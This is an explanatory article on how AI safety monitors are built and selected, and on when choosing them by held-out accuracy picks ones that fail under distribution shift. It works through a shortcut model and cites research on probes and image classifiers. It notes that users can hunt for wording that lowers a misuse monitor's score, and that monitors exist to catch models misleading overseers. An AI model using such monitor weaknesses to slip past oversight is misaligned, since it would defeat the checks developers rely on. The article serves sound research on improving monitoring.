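# Does choosing safety monitors by held-out accuracy favour fragile ones?

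## What is a safety monitor, and how is one chosen from many?

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states for deception or misuse. Developers run monitors alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to catch, for example, a user asking for help with a cyberattack or a model trying to mislead its overseers. A high score may block a reply or send the conversation to a person or to a check that uses more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one such arrangement for the company's internal traffic, in which activation probes are followed by a model-based reviewer, then two layers of automated investigation and a human response.

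Developers usually train many monitors, score each on labelled examples held out of training, and choose the one that scores best. Those examples tend to come from the same sources as the training data, while the conversations the monitor later checks may not. Whether choosing monitors this way favours fragile ones is a separate question from whether monitors are fragile in general.

### Kinds of monitor

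A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own long list of numbers, its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations *x* by a list of learned weights *w*, averages the results over the text, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

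score = σ(average of *w·x* over all tokens + *b*)

Here σ is the logistic function, and training finds the *w* and *b* that best separate the labelled examples. Probes need very little compute to run, because the language model has already computed the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes used six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language models to spot conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. Probes can also be more elaborate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the company Reflection AI that has about 350,000 learned parameters, keeps a running memory of the conversation, and gives a new harm score at every token.

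A fine-tuned text classifier works from the text alone. McKenzie and colleagues built theirs by replacing the final layer of a pre-trained language model, which predicts the next token, with a classification layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples. The output is also a number. Some designs fall between linear probes and separate classifiers. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the monitored model. This outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, while linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

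The remaining common kind, a prompted language model, needs no training. A developer writes instructions, appends the conversation, and reads the verdict from the model's reply. The form of the verdict varies widely. Alfano and colleagues asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. McKenzie and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prewritten continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had the company's model Claude assess each conversation right after replying. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

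These kinds of monitor overlap. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends "prompted probing", which combines a monitoring prompt with a probe, when a developer has enough compute for it. Developers also run several kinds together. *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of its probes were uncorrelated with those of its text classifiers, which is a reason to use both.

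### Scores and thresholds

A monitor flags a case when its score is above a threshold that someone has set. With a threshold of 0.8, a probe flags a conversation that scores 0.83 but not one that scores 0.78. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day gets 10,000 false alarms a day. Developers therefore usually set this rate first and then measure the share of harmful cases the monitor catches, which is called the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

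Zhang and colleagues report a detection rate of 78% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their "bad cases" were conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, so the figure measures agreement with another monitor. Such labels are common, and any error in them affects every score computed from them.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A misuse monitor with an AUROC of 0.91 scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one about 91 times in 100. A monitor with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged more than 0.91 across their test datasets, yet the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate (the best language-model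 monitor caught 55%). A developer may therefore choose a different monitor when ranking by AUROC than when ranking by detection rate. Here, "held-out accuracy" loosely means any of these scores, measured on unseen examples from the same sources as the training data.

### How a candidate pool arises

Someone who trains a probe has to settle which layer to use, which token's activations to take (the last one, say, or an average), how strongly to penalise large weights, which random seed to start from, and which labelled data to train on. The penalty, known as regularisation, discourages a probe from fitting quirks of its training examples. None of these choices has an obvious right answer, so developers try several values of each, and the numbers multiply. Take a model with 80 layers, and try 4 token positions, 5 regularisation strengths, 10 seeds and 6 training sets:

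80 × 4 × 5 × 10 × 6 = 96,000 probes

The developer will pick one monitor from this set of trained monitors, called the candidate pool. Few teams would train all 96,000. Changing the random seed adds no new candidates for a plain logistic probe with regularisation, because its training problem has a single best solution, but seeds do matter for probes with hidden layers or attention.

Published pools of candidate monitors run to hundreds. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, combined 6 training sets with 80 layers to get 480 probes for telling test prompts from real use. Alfano and colleagues combined 6 probe designs, 3 layers, 2 smoothing windows, 3 learning rates, 2 learning-rate schedules and 3 settings of the training loss, for a total of 648 configurations. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building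 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained each of their designs from 100 different seeds.

Pools of the other kinds of monitor are smaller because each member takes more resources to make or run. For a prompted monitor, the pool consists of wordings and models. Kramár and colleagues tried eight further prompts, saw no significant improvement, and kept the original. Fine-tuned classifiers can vary substantially with the seed alone, as McKenzie and colleagues found with theirs. They also found large differences in how well two base models carried over to new datasets.

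### The usual selection rule

The standard procedure splits the labelled data into three parts. Developers train every candidate on the training set, score each one on the validation set, keep the top scorer, and report its performance on the test set. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, for example, five parts, train on four and score on the fifth, repeat until each part has been held out once, and average the scores. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses five-part cross-validation to choose the layer, token position and regularisation strength for a probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. This is not a safety task, but the selection procedure is the same. McKenzie and colleagues also used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of 80.

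Teams use different scores to choose a monitor. Alfano and colleagues averaged two detection rates on validation data, one for passages within a conversation and one for whole conversations, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. They used this average to pick settings for the designs they compared with their own. Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data from each design's 100 seeds.

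There is a sound argument for the rule as long as the data stay the same. Suppose the validation set holds *n* independent examples and the pool holds *K* monitors, none of them trained on those examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, there is at least a 95% chance that every monitor's validation accuracy lies within √(ln(40*K*) / 2*n*) of its true accuracy on data of that kind. With 10,000 examples, this margin is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 monitors and 2.8 for 96,000. If every monitor falls within the margin, the chosen monitor's true accuracy is at most twice the margin below that of the best monitor in the pool. A large pool therefore adds little risk by itself if the validation set is large. The bound holds only for new examples from the same sources.

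Researchers sometimes depart from the rule. Nguyen and colleagues scored their 480 probes on one dataset and kept the best probe for each of the 6 training sets. The top scorer had an AUROC of 0.829, but the researchers used the runner-up, at 0.816, because it did best across a range of other datasets. The top scorer had an advantage because its training data came from the same benchmark as the scoring data. It still came second on the other datasets, so the held-out scores were at most mildly misleading.

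### Distribution shift and shortcuts

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a monitor was trained and validated on and the data it is later used on. Kramár and colleagues trained their simplest linear probe on short prompts. It missed about 14% of short cyberattack requests but 99% of requests buried in very long prompts full of computer code. A shift can also change how often a threshold flags harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, but it flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in an outside collection of coding work.

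One reason for such failures is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but predicts it differently, or not at all, after a shift. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and that the rating changed when they deleted the word "emergency". They had tried to prevent this by filtering out training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. Held-out data from the same sources contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a monitor can rely on one without losing accuracy on the validation set.

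### Three separate claims

People who worry that held-out accuracy favours fragile monitors may have any of three things in mind.

- General loss: every monitor in the pool does worse after the shift than it did on held-out data.
- No ranking: held-out scores do not tell the candidates that will do well after the shift from those that will do badly.
- Reversed ranking: the candidates with higher held-out scores tend to do worse after the shift.

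Strictly speaking, the usual rule favours fragile monitors only if there is reversed ranking. If there is no ranking, the rule is no better than picking a candidate at random. General loss is not evidence for or against the rule.

Two quantities help to keep the claims apart. Selection gain is how much better the chosen monitor does after a shift than a random member of the candidate pool. Selection regret is how much worse it does than the best member. If *S* stands for a monitor's score after the shift, then

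selection gain = *S*(chosen) − average *S* in the pool

selection regret = highest *S* in the pool − *S*(chosen)

Regret is never negative, but gain can be. A gain that averages about zero over many pools and shifts, along with a near-zero correlation between held-out and shifted scores, would be evidence for no ranking. Reversed ranking requires a reliably negative gain. A single negative gain proves little, since a monitor picked at random also scores below the pool's average much of the time. To test for general loss, a researcher needs only each monitor's score before and after the shift.

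A large drop in accuracy does not by itself show that selection went wrong. If a shift lowers every candidate's accuracy by exactly 30 points, the monitor with the best held-out score is still the best in the pool. Its regret is zero, and no other way of choosing from that pool would have helped. The developer then needs better candidates, perhaps from more varied training data. Selection can also go wrong when the pool's average accuracy holds steady, because the shift may reverse the candidates' ranking.

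The seed experiment of Kramár and colleagues illustrates both quantities, since all its test sets differed from the training and validation data. They compared the seed that scored best on validation with the median seed, which can stand in for a random pick. Choosing by validation gave a small gain, lowering the weighted test error by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across designs. The regret was often larger, as the best seed on the test data was "frequently much better" than the chosen one. These results count against reversed ranking in these pools and suggest that validation scores were only a weak guide to how the seeds would rank on the test data. Kramár and colleagues think a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one. The measured regret is probably somewhat inflated, however, because the best of 100 seeds on a finite test set leads partly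 by luck.

The size of the gain also depends on which other monitors are in the pool. Kramár and colleagues found much wider gaps between designs than between seeds. The median seed of the best design had a test error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the simplest linear probe. If a pool contains many weak designs, almost any selection rule can look good, because avoiding the obvious failures is enough to beat a random pick. Ranking the few monitors whose held-out scores are nearly tied at the top is harder and more relevant to a developer's final decision.

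## When does the best held-out score belong to the wrong monitor?

A shortcut can raise a monitor's accuracy on held-out data and lower it after the data shifts. Whether held-out scores then favour the wrong monitor depends on how the candidates differ. We can work this out exactly in a model with only two features.

### A model with two signals

Let *y* be the label of a conversation: +1 if it is deceptive and −1 if it is honest, with both equally common. A monitor reads two features:

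genuine signal: *g* = 1.5*y* + noise

shortcut: *s* = 1.0*y* + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The genuine signal might be a pattern in the activations that tracks deception itself, while the shortcut might be a writing style that the deceptive training examples happen to share. After the shift, the shortcut changes sign, so *s* = −1.0*y* + noise, while the genuine signal is unchanged.

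Each monitor adds up the two features with its own weights and flags the conversation if the total is above zero:

score = *g* cos θ + *s* sin θ

The angle θ sets how much the monitor relies on the shortcut. At 0° it ignores the shortcut, and at 90° it uses nothing else. For a deceptive conversation before the shift, the average score is 1.5 cos θ + sin θ. The noise in the score has variance cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 at every angle. The chance that the score is above zero is therefore Φ(1.5 cos θ + sin θ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Honest conversations are the mirror image, so the same figure applies to them. The shift only changes the sign of the shortcut's term:

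accuracy before the shift = Φ(1.5 cos θ + sin θ)

accuracy after the shift = Φ(1.5 cos θ − sin θ)

| θ | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 15° | 95.6% | 88.3% |
| 33.7° | 96.4% | 75.6% |
| 45° | 96.1% | 63.8% |
| 60° | 94.7% | 45.4% |

Suppose the pool holds the monitors at 0°, 33.7° and 60°. By held-out accuracy we would pick the one at 33.7°, which weights the two features in proportion to their strength, because no other angle does better on held-out data. After the shift this monitor scores 75.6%, while a random pick from the three would average 71.4%, so the selection gain is about 4 points. The monitor at 0° still scores 93.3%, so the selection regret is nearly 18 points.

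Choosing by held-out accuracy helped here because it avoided the monitor that does worse than guessing, but the monitor it picked was still much less accurate than the best one. The gain is positive even though the rank correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy is −0.5, because the correlation reflects all three monitors and the gain depends only on how the top scorer performs after the shift.

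If the monitor at 15° replaces the one at 60°, the rule still picks 33.7°, but the pool's average after the shift is 85.7% and the gain is −10 points. The held-out ranking is then the exact reverse of the ranking after the shift. With monitors at 33.7°, 45° and 60°, the two rankings match and the regret is zero. More weight on the shortcut lowers shifted accuracy in both pools, but it raises held-out accuracy up to 33.7° and lowers it beyond that angle.

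The strength of the shift matters too. Suppose the shortcut weakens from 1.0*y* to *cy* instead of flipping. The monitor at 0° overtakes the one at 33.7° only when *c* is below about 0.45, so if the shortcut keeps half its strength, choosing by held-out accuracy still gives the better of the two. If the shortcut disappears, the monitor at 33.7° scores 89.4%, a regret of about 4 points. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and argues that many standard test sets do not meet them.

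A monitor can also have the higher average accuracy but do worse on a subset of conversations. If the shortcut flips in only one conversation in ten, the monitor at 33.7° averages 94.3% and beats the one at 0°, although it does far worse on the tenth that flipped. Choosing it would be a mistake if that tenth contained the attacks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found subsets of this kind in real image and text data (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025).

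*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) models a shortcut as the target plus noise, and the shift changes only the amount of noise. Teney and colleagues prove that, if this amount changes enough, giving a linear model one more shortcut lowers its error before the shift and raises it afterwards. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) reports a simulation in which the shortcut's sign flips. Standard training reached 84% accuracy on held-out data and 39% after the flip, while a method designed to avoid the shortcut reached 71% and 58%. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have favoured standard training, which did worse than guessing after the flip.

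### What the candidates differ in

Now suppose that every candidate ignores the shortcut, but some read the genuine signal less precisely than others. One may have had too few training examples, or may use a layer where the signal is blurred. If this adds independent readout noise with standard deviation τ to the score, accuracy becomes

Φ(1.5 / √(1 + τ²))

This gives 93.3% for τ = 0, 85.6% for τ = 1 and 74.9% for τ = 2. The shift changes none of these figures because no monitor uses the shortcut, so the held-out ranking is correct and the regret is zero.

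The ranking also holds if all candidates share some reliance on the shortcut. At 33.7°, every monitor loses accuracy after the shift, but the one with the least readout noise is still the best. The order reverses only past 56.3°, where the shortcut outweighs the genuine signal after the shift, so monitors with less readout noise make more errors.

In this model, the same shift can preserve or reverse the held-out ranking, depending on how the monitors differ. Choosing by held-out score usually works well when they differ in precision, but it can backfire when they differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. Real pools probably contain both kinds of variation.

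*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives a theorem for a similar model with many features. The label is again ±1, the features are normally distributed, and the monitors are linear. The shift rescales the average features by a factor α and the noise by a factor γ, then moves the averages a distance β in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, a given classifier satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / *d*)

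Here *d* is the number of features, σ is the original noise level, and Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy back into the corresponding *z*. The right-hand side shrinks as *d* grows, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any classifier chosen beforehand. With 5,000 features, β equal to γσ and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.04, or roughly half a percentage point at accuracies near 93%. Apart from this small error, a higher held-out score means a higher shifted score.

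The theorem applies only when the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. The shift in the two-signal model breaks this condition because it acts on the feature whose weight differs between the monitors. *Accuracy on the Line* also notes that the relationship can break down when an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. This is a realistic worry for a misuse monitor because users who want to evade it can look for wording that lowers its score.

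Noisy labels can also reverse the ranking. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Such a classifier can memorise wrong labels by placing small weights on many irrelevant features. These weights may do little harm on held-out data, but their effects add up if a shift moves the features in the opposite direction to the weights. The paper proves that the classifier is then likely to misclassify examples that were close to the decision boundary before the shift. The bound on the error gets worse as the classifier uses more irrelevant features.

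In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data. Ranking monitors trained on different amounts of data by held-out accuracy could therefore reverse their order on shifted data. In their image experiments, however, a shortcut without label noise did not reverse the ranking, nor did label noise when the models stopped short of fitting every example. A strongly regularised probe may therefore be less exposed to this problem, even when its labels come from another imperfect classifier.

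How much a trained monitor relies on a shortcut depends partly on how strong the shortcut is relative to the genuine signal. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a project that used an automated research system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this with 37 features of text. The researcher trained classifiers to distinguish passages in which two features always went together, such as Spanish code, from passages with neither, such as English prose. The researcher then tested the classifiers on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature they had followed.

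When two features were always present or absent together in the training data, probes on a small language model mostly learned the one that changed the average activations more. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest of the 37 features. The experiment was harsher than most training sets, where two such features sometimes occur separately. The researcher gave the overall account around an 80% chance of being right, and thought it likely that at least one conclusion was wrong.

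Suppose the genuine signal in the two-signal model is weak, with a strength of 0.5, and the shortcut has a strength of 1.5. The monitor with the best held-out accuracy then has an angle of 71.6°. It scores 94.3% before the shortcut flips and 10.3% after. A monitor that ignores the shortcut scores 69.1% both times, but a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would reject it.

### Near-perfect scores and chance

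The accuracies in the two-signal model are true accuracies, which a developer could measure only with unlimited data. A real validation set is finite, so chance affects which monitor scores best, especially when the candidates are close in accuracy. Suppose 100 monitors are each right 99% of the time, and each is tested on 1,000 examples. They will make 10 errors each on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the errors are independent, the luckiest monitor will make about 3 errors and score about 99.7%, even though its true accuracy is 99%.

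*Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains for the general case that when all candidates are equally good, the one with the largest error in its favour wins. If the errors are normally distributed, the average overestimate equals their standard deviation multiplied by the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws, which is about 2.5 for 100 draws. The standard deviation here is 0.31 percentage points, so the average overestimate is 0.79 points. The exact calculation, which treats each answer as right or wrong, gives 0.69 points. This is lower because no monitor can make fewer than zero mistakes.

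*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) measured a much larger gap with very small tests. It used three pools of eight simple classifiers, all more than 95% accurate, and tested each classifier on its own set of eight examples. A model based on the normal distribution predicted that the best score would exceed the best true accuracy by 7.6 to 7.9 percentage points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

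Scoring all candidates on the same validation set, as is usual, reduces the role of luck. Similar monitors tend to miss the same hard examples, so a lucky draw of easy examples raises all their scores together without changing their order. Suppose that half of each monitor's errors come from examples that every candidate gets wrong, and the other half are independent. The best of the 100 will then score about 99.45%, not 99.7%. If all the monitors make exactly the same errors, selection adds no overestimate, though the whole pool may still look somewhat better or worse than it is, depending on the draw.

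Real classifiers share many errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Models from large automated searches over training settings were also highly similar to one another, and these models resemble a pool of probes.

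Viakhirev and colleagues directly tested the benefit of sharing questions. They compared eight ways of prompting and sampling from one language model on a multiple-choice benchmark, with a budget of 64 questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the best observed score exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and the regret was 0.4 points. When each answered its own eight questions, the overestimate was 18.9 points and the regret was 2.5 points. Part of the improvement from sharing comes from testing each candidate on eight times as many questions. That alone would cut the noise by a factor of about 2.8, whereas the overestimate fell by a factor of six.

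If the candidates are equally good, picking the luckiest does no harm on data of the same kind. Luck matters when monitors with nearly equal held-out accuracy perform differently after a shift. In the two-signal model, the monitors at 33.7° and 45° differ by 0.3 points on held-out data and by 12 points after the flip. On a shared validation set of 1,000 examples, the monitor at 45° will tie with or beat the other about a quarter of the time. This kind of chance makes the choice among the leaders more random, and so produces no ranking. It does not by itself produce reversed ranking, because luck on the validation set is unrelated to performance after the shift.

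### Underspecification

A larger validation set removes this kind of luck, but it cannot separate monitors whose true held-out accuracies are equal. Suppose the shortcut exactly copies the genuine signal, including its noise, in both the training and held-out data. A monitor that gives weight *w* to the genuine signal and 1 − *w* to the shortcut then produces the same scores for every value of *w*, so its held-out accuracy is always 93.3%. If the shortcut changes sign after the shift, accuracy stays at 93.3% when *w* is above one half but drops to 6.7% when *w* is below it.

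D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. Those predictors may have learned different rules, and incidental choices such as the random seed decide which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, in which the best held-out score requires the shortcut. The monitor at 33.7° is an example of structural failure, and the exact copy is an example of underspecification. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for the conflict between held-out and shifted performance, which can cause held-out scores to rank models backwards.

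D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread means the choice of seed, which hardly mattered on ordinary images, made a difference of several points on pixelated ones.

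Held-out accuracy gave little help in choosing among the 50. For each type of image corruption, the confidence interval for the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images included zero. The held-out scores varied so little that their order may have been mostly chance. D'Amour and colleagues checked this with a permutation test, which compares the observed spread with the spread that randomly distributed errors would produce, and found that the held-out differences were consistent with random errors. On ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the differences were too large to be explained by chance, so some seeds really were better than others.

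Linear models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different variants to represent groups of closely correlated ones. All performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more among non-British participants. Held-out scores only very weakly predicted performance in the non-British group, with a rank correlation of 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20).

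*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between training seeds to a statistical model of false claims that one medical imaging model beats another. In its simulations, this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to show that a new model is better. The same caution applies to a developer who compares two monitor designs after training each from a single seed.

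## What has research on image and text classifiers found?

Researchers have trained thousands of image and text classifiers and tested each one on held-out data and after a distribution shift. In most of these comparisons, classifiers with higher held-out accuracy also did better after the shift. In some, the classifiers with higher held-out accuracy did worse, mainly where the classifiers relied on different features and the shift changed what those features predicted.

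### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence in favour of held-out accuracy comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on held-out data, and for most shifts the points fell close to a rising straight line.

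The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy). Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% become 0, 1 and 2, so a gain near the top of the scale raises the transformed value more than an equal gain in the middle. The transformation keeps the models in the same order, so if they all lie on a rising line, their ranking on held-out data is also their ranking after the shift.

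Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. These are some of their results:

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
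| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection made in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
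| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Models often lost substantial accuracy on the shifted data, but their ranking hardly changed, so choosing by held-out accuracy would still have picked models that did comparatively well on that data.

The pattern also held when Miller and colleagues varied how they trained a given kind of model. For CIFAR-10.2, they changed the model size, regularisation and optimiser, scored networks throughout training, and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the data. R² was 0.99 in each case. These choices probably affect how well a model learns the task more than which features it uses, and the two-signal model also predicts a reliable ranking when models differ in this way.

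Such a varied pool makes ranking look easier than it is for a developer choosing among the leading models. Suppose R² is 0.99 across the pool, and the standard deviation of the leaders' held-out scores is a tenth of the whole pool's (both after the probit transformation). If the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy among the leaders is about 0.7. With an R² of 0.94, as for the brightness shift, it is about 0.37. Leaders with higher held-out accuracy would still tend to do better under shift, but the one with the highest held-out accuracy would often not be the best.

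Miller and colleagues also recorded shifts with no clear linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. In Camelyon17, classifiers look for tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced it but did not eliminate it.

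Another exception was random noise added to the CIFAR-10 photographs, for which R² was 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. The two kinds of noise were similar in magnitude, so the size of a shift does not by itself determine whether classifiers keep their ranking.

### Pools whose members use different features

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because their pools of models lacked the right kind of variety. To test this, they took ten networks that the creators of Camelyon17 had trained from different seeds. They froze every layer except the last, a linear classifier applied to the network's internal features, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for 1 to 10 epochs (passes through the data). This produced 1,000 standard classifiers, which closely resemble linear activation probes.

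They made a second pool by training 24 linear classifiers at a time and penalising them for being alike:

loss = classification loss + 10 × diversity loss

For every pair of classifiers, the diversity loss adds the dot product of their gradients, which describe how each classifier's output responds to small changes in each feature. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, so training pushes them towards different features. Repeating the training for every network, seed and number of epochs gave 24,000 classifiers.

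Among the standard classifiers built on a single network, held-out accuracy varied little, but classifiers with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. Most of this pattern came from the number of training epochs, and the retraining seed made little difference. The diverse classifiers covered a wider range of held-out accuracy and showed the decline clearly. They also showed a rising trend, which suggests that accuracy at the new hospital rises with held-out accuracy up to some point and then falls.

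Choosing the classifier with the best held-out score from such a pool gives selection regret, because that classifier lies past the peak. The selection gain can still be positive, as in the two-signal model, if the pool contains enough weak classifiers, meaning those before the peak.

The usual way of building a pool of models can hide the decline. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the standard classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal held-out accuracy but widely varying accuracy on shifted data. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same vertical line on this dataset and reported no inverse patterns on any dataset. Adding more architectures may not help, since different architectures often learn similar features. Studies that keep only the models with the best held-out accuracy cannot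 detect a trade-off.

Teney and colleagues then tested five more datasets without the diversity method. They trained standard architectures using the ordinary procedure and several common variants, with ten seeds each, and scored the models after every epoch. Inverse patterns appeared to some extent in four of the five datasets. Two clear examples were Waterbirds, in which the background of a photograph usually matches the type of bird, and WildTime-arXiv, in which models classify papers from different years by subject. In both, the epochs with the best held-out accuracy differed from those with the best shifted accuracy.

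They also found inverse patterns in published results on text. One study had tested several methods on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training sets for this task are known to contain shortcuts. On three benchmarks with severe shifts, the methods that did better on held-out data did worse after the shift. The same study found a positive correlation for question answering, where the shifts were milder.

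Teney and colleagues suggest informally that the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data depends on the size of the shift. Under small shifts, the two rise together. Larger shifts make more features misleading, so the correlation can vanish or turn negative, and under extreme shifts no model does well. The noise experiment of Miller and colleagues shows that size is not the only factor, because two shifts of similar size can have very different effects on the ranking of models.

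These results show that reversed ranking occurs on real data, but not how often, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. They chose settings for the diversity method that would give a wide range of held-out accuracies, so the 24,000 classifiers do not represent what an ordinary search would produce. The standard classifiers are better evidence about ordinary practice, and among them the decline occurred within a narrow range of held-out scores. Methods that use extra knowledge about Camelyon17 have exceeded both the best held-out and the best shifted accuracy in these pools, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit.

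### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Label noise can reverse the ranking even when nobody has deliberately diversified the pool. Sanyal and colleagues showed this first with coloured handwritten digits. The classifier had to decide whether a digit was below five, and the digit's colour was a shortcut. They changed some labels at random, trained networks to fit every training example, and tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less closely tied to the label. With little label noise, accuracy on these digits rose with held-out accuracy, but with more noise the correlation became negative.

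A second experiment used satellite images in which the geographic region was a shortcut for the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and regularisation:

| Training labels | Do the models fit every training example? | Correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | No | Positive but weaker |
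| Noisy | Yes | Negative |

The experiment shows that memorised errors can reverse a ranking. But the noise was heavy, with a probability of 0.5 for each label, so the result is little evidence of what would happen in a dataset where one label in fifty is wrong.

Their theorem sets out conditions under which a linear classifier fails. The shift leaves the genuine features alone and moves only the irrelevant ones. Let *k* be the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses. The theorem then requires three things:

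- Each of these features has a weight whose absolute size is between τ and *M*.
- The shift moves the features against their weights by γ on average, with larger weights counting for more.
- Before the shift, no example classified as positive has a score above τγ*k*.

If *C* is the largest of those scores and σ bounds the randomness of the shift in each feature, the chance that the shift turns a positive classification into a negative one is at least

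1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = *k*(τγ − *C*/*k*)² / (2σ²*M*²)

For example, if a classifier gives every irrelevant feature a weight of 0.01, then τ and *M* are both 0.01. With γ = 0.2, σ = 1 and a largest score *C* of 0.5, the theorem guarantees nothing at 250 irrelevant features, where Γ is zero. It guarantees an error rate of at least 67% at 400 features and at least 98% at 600.

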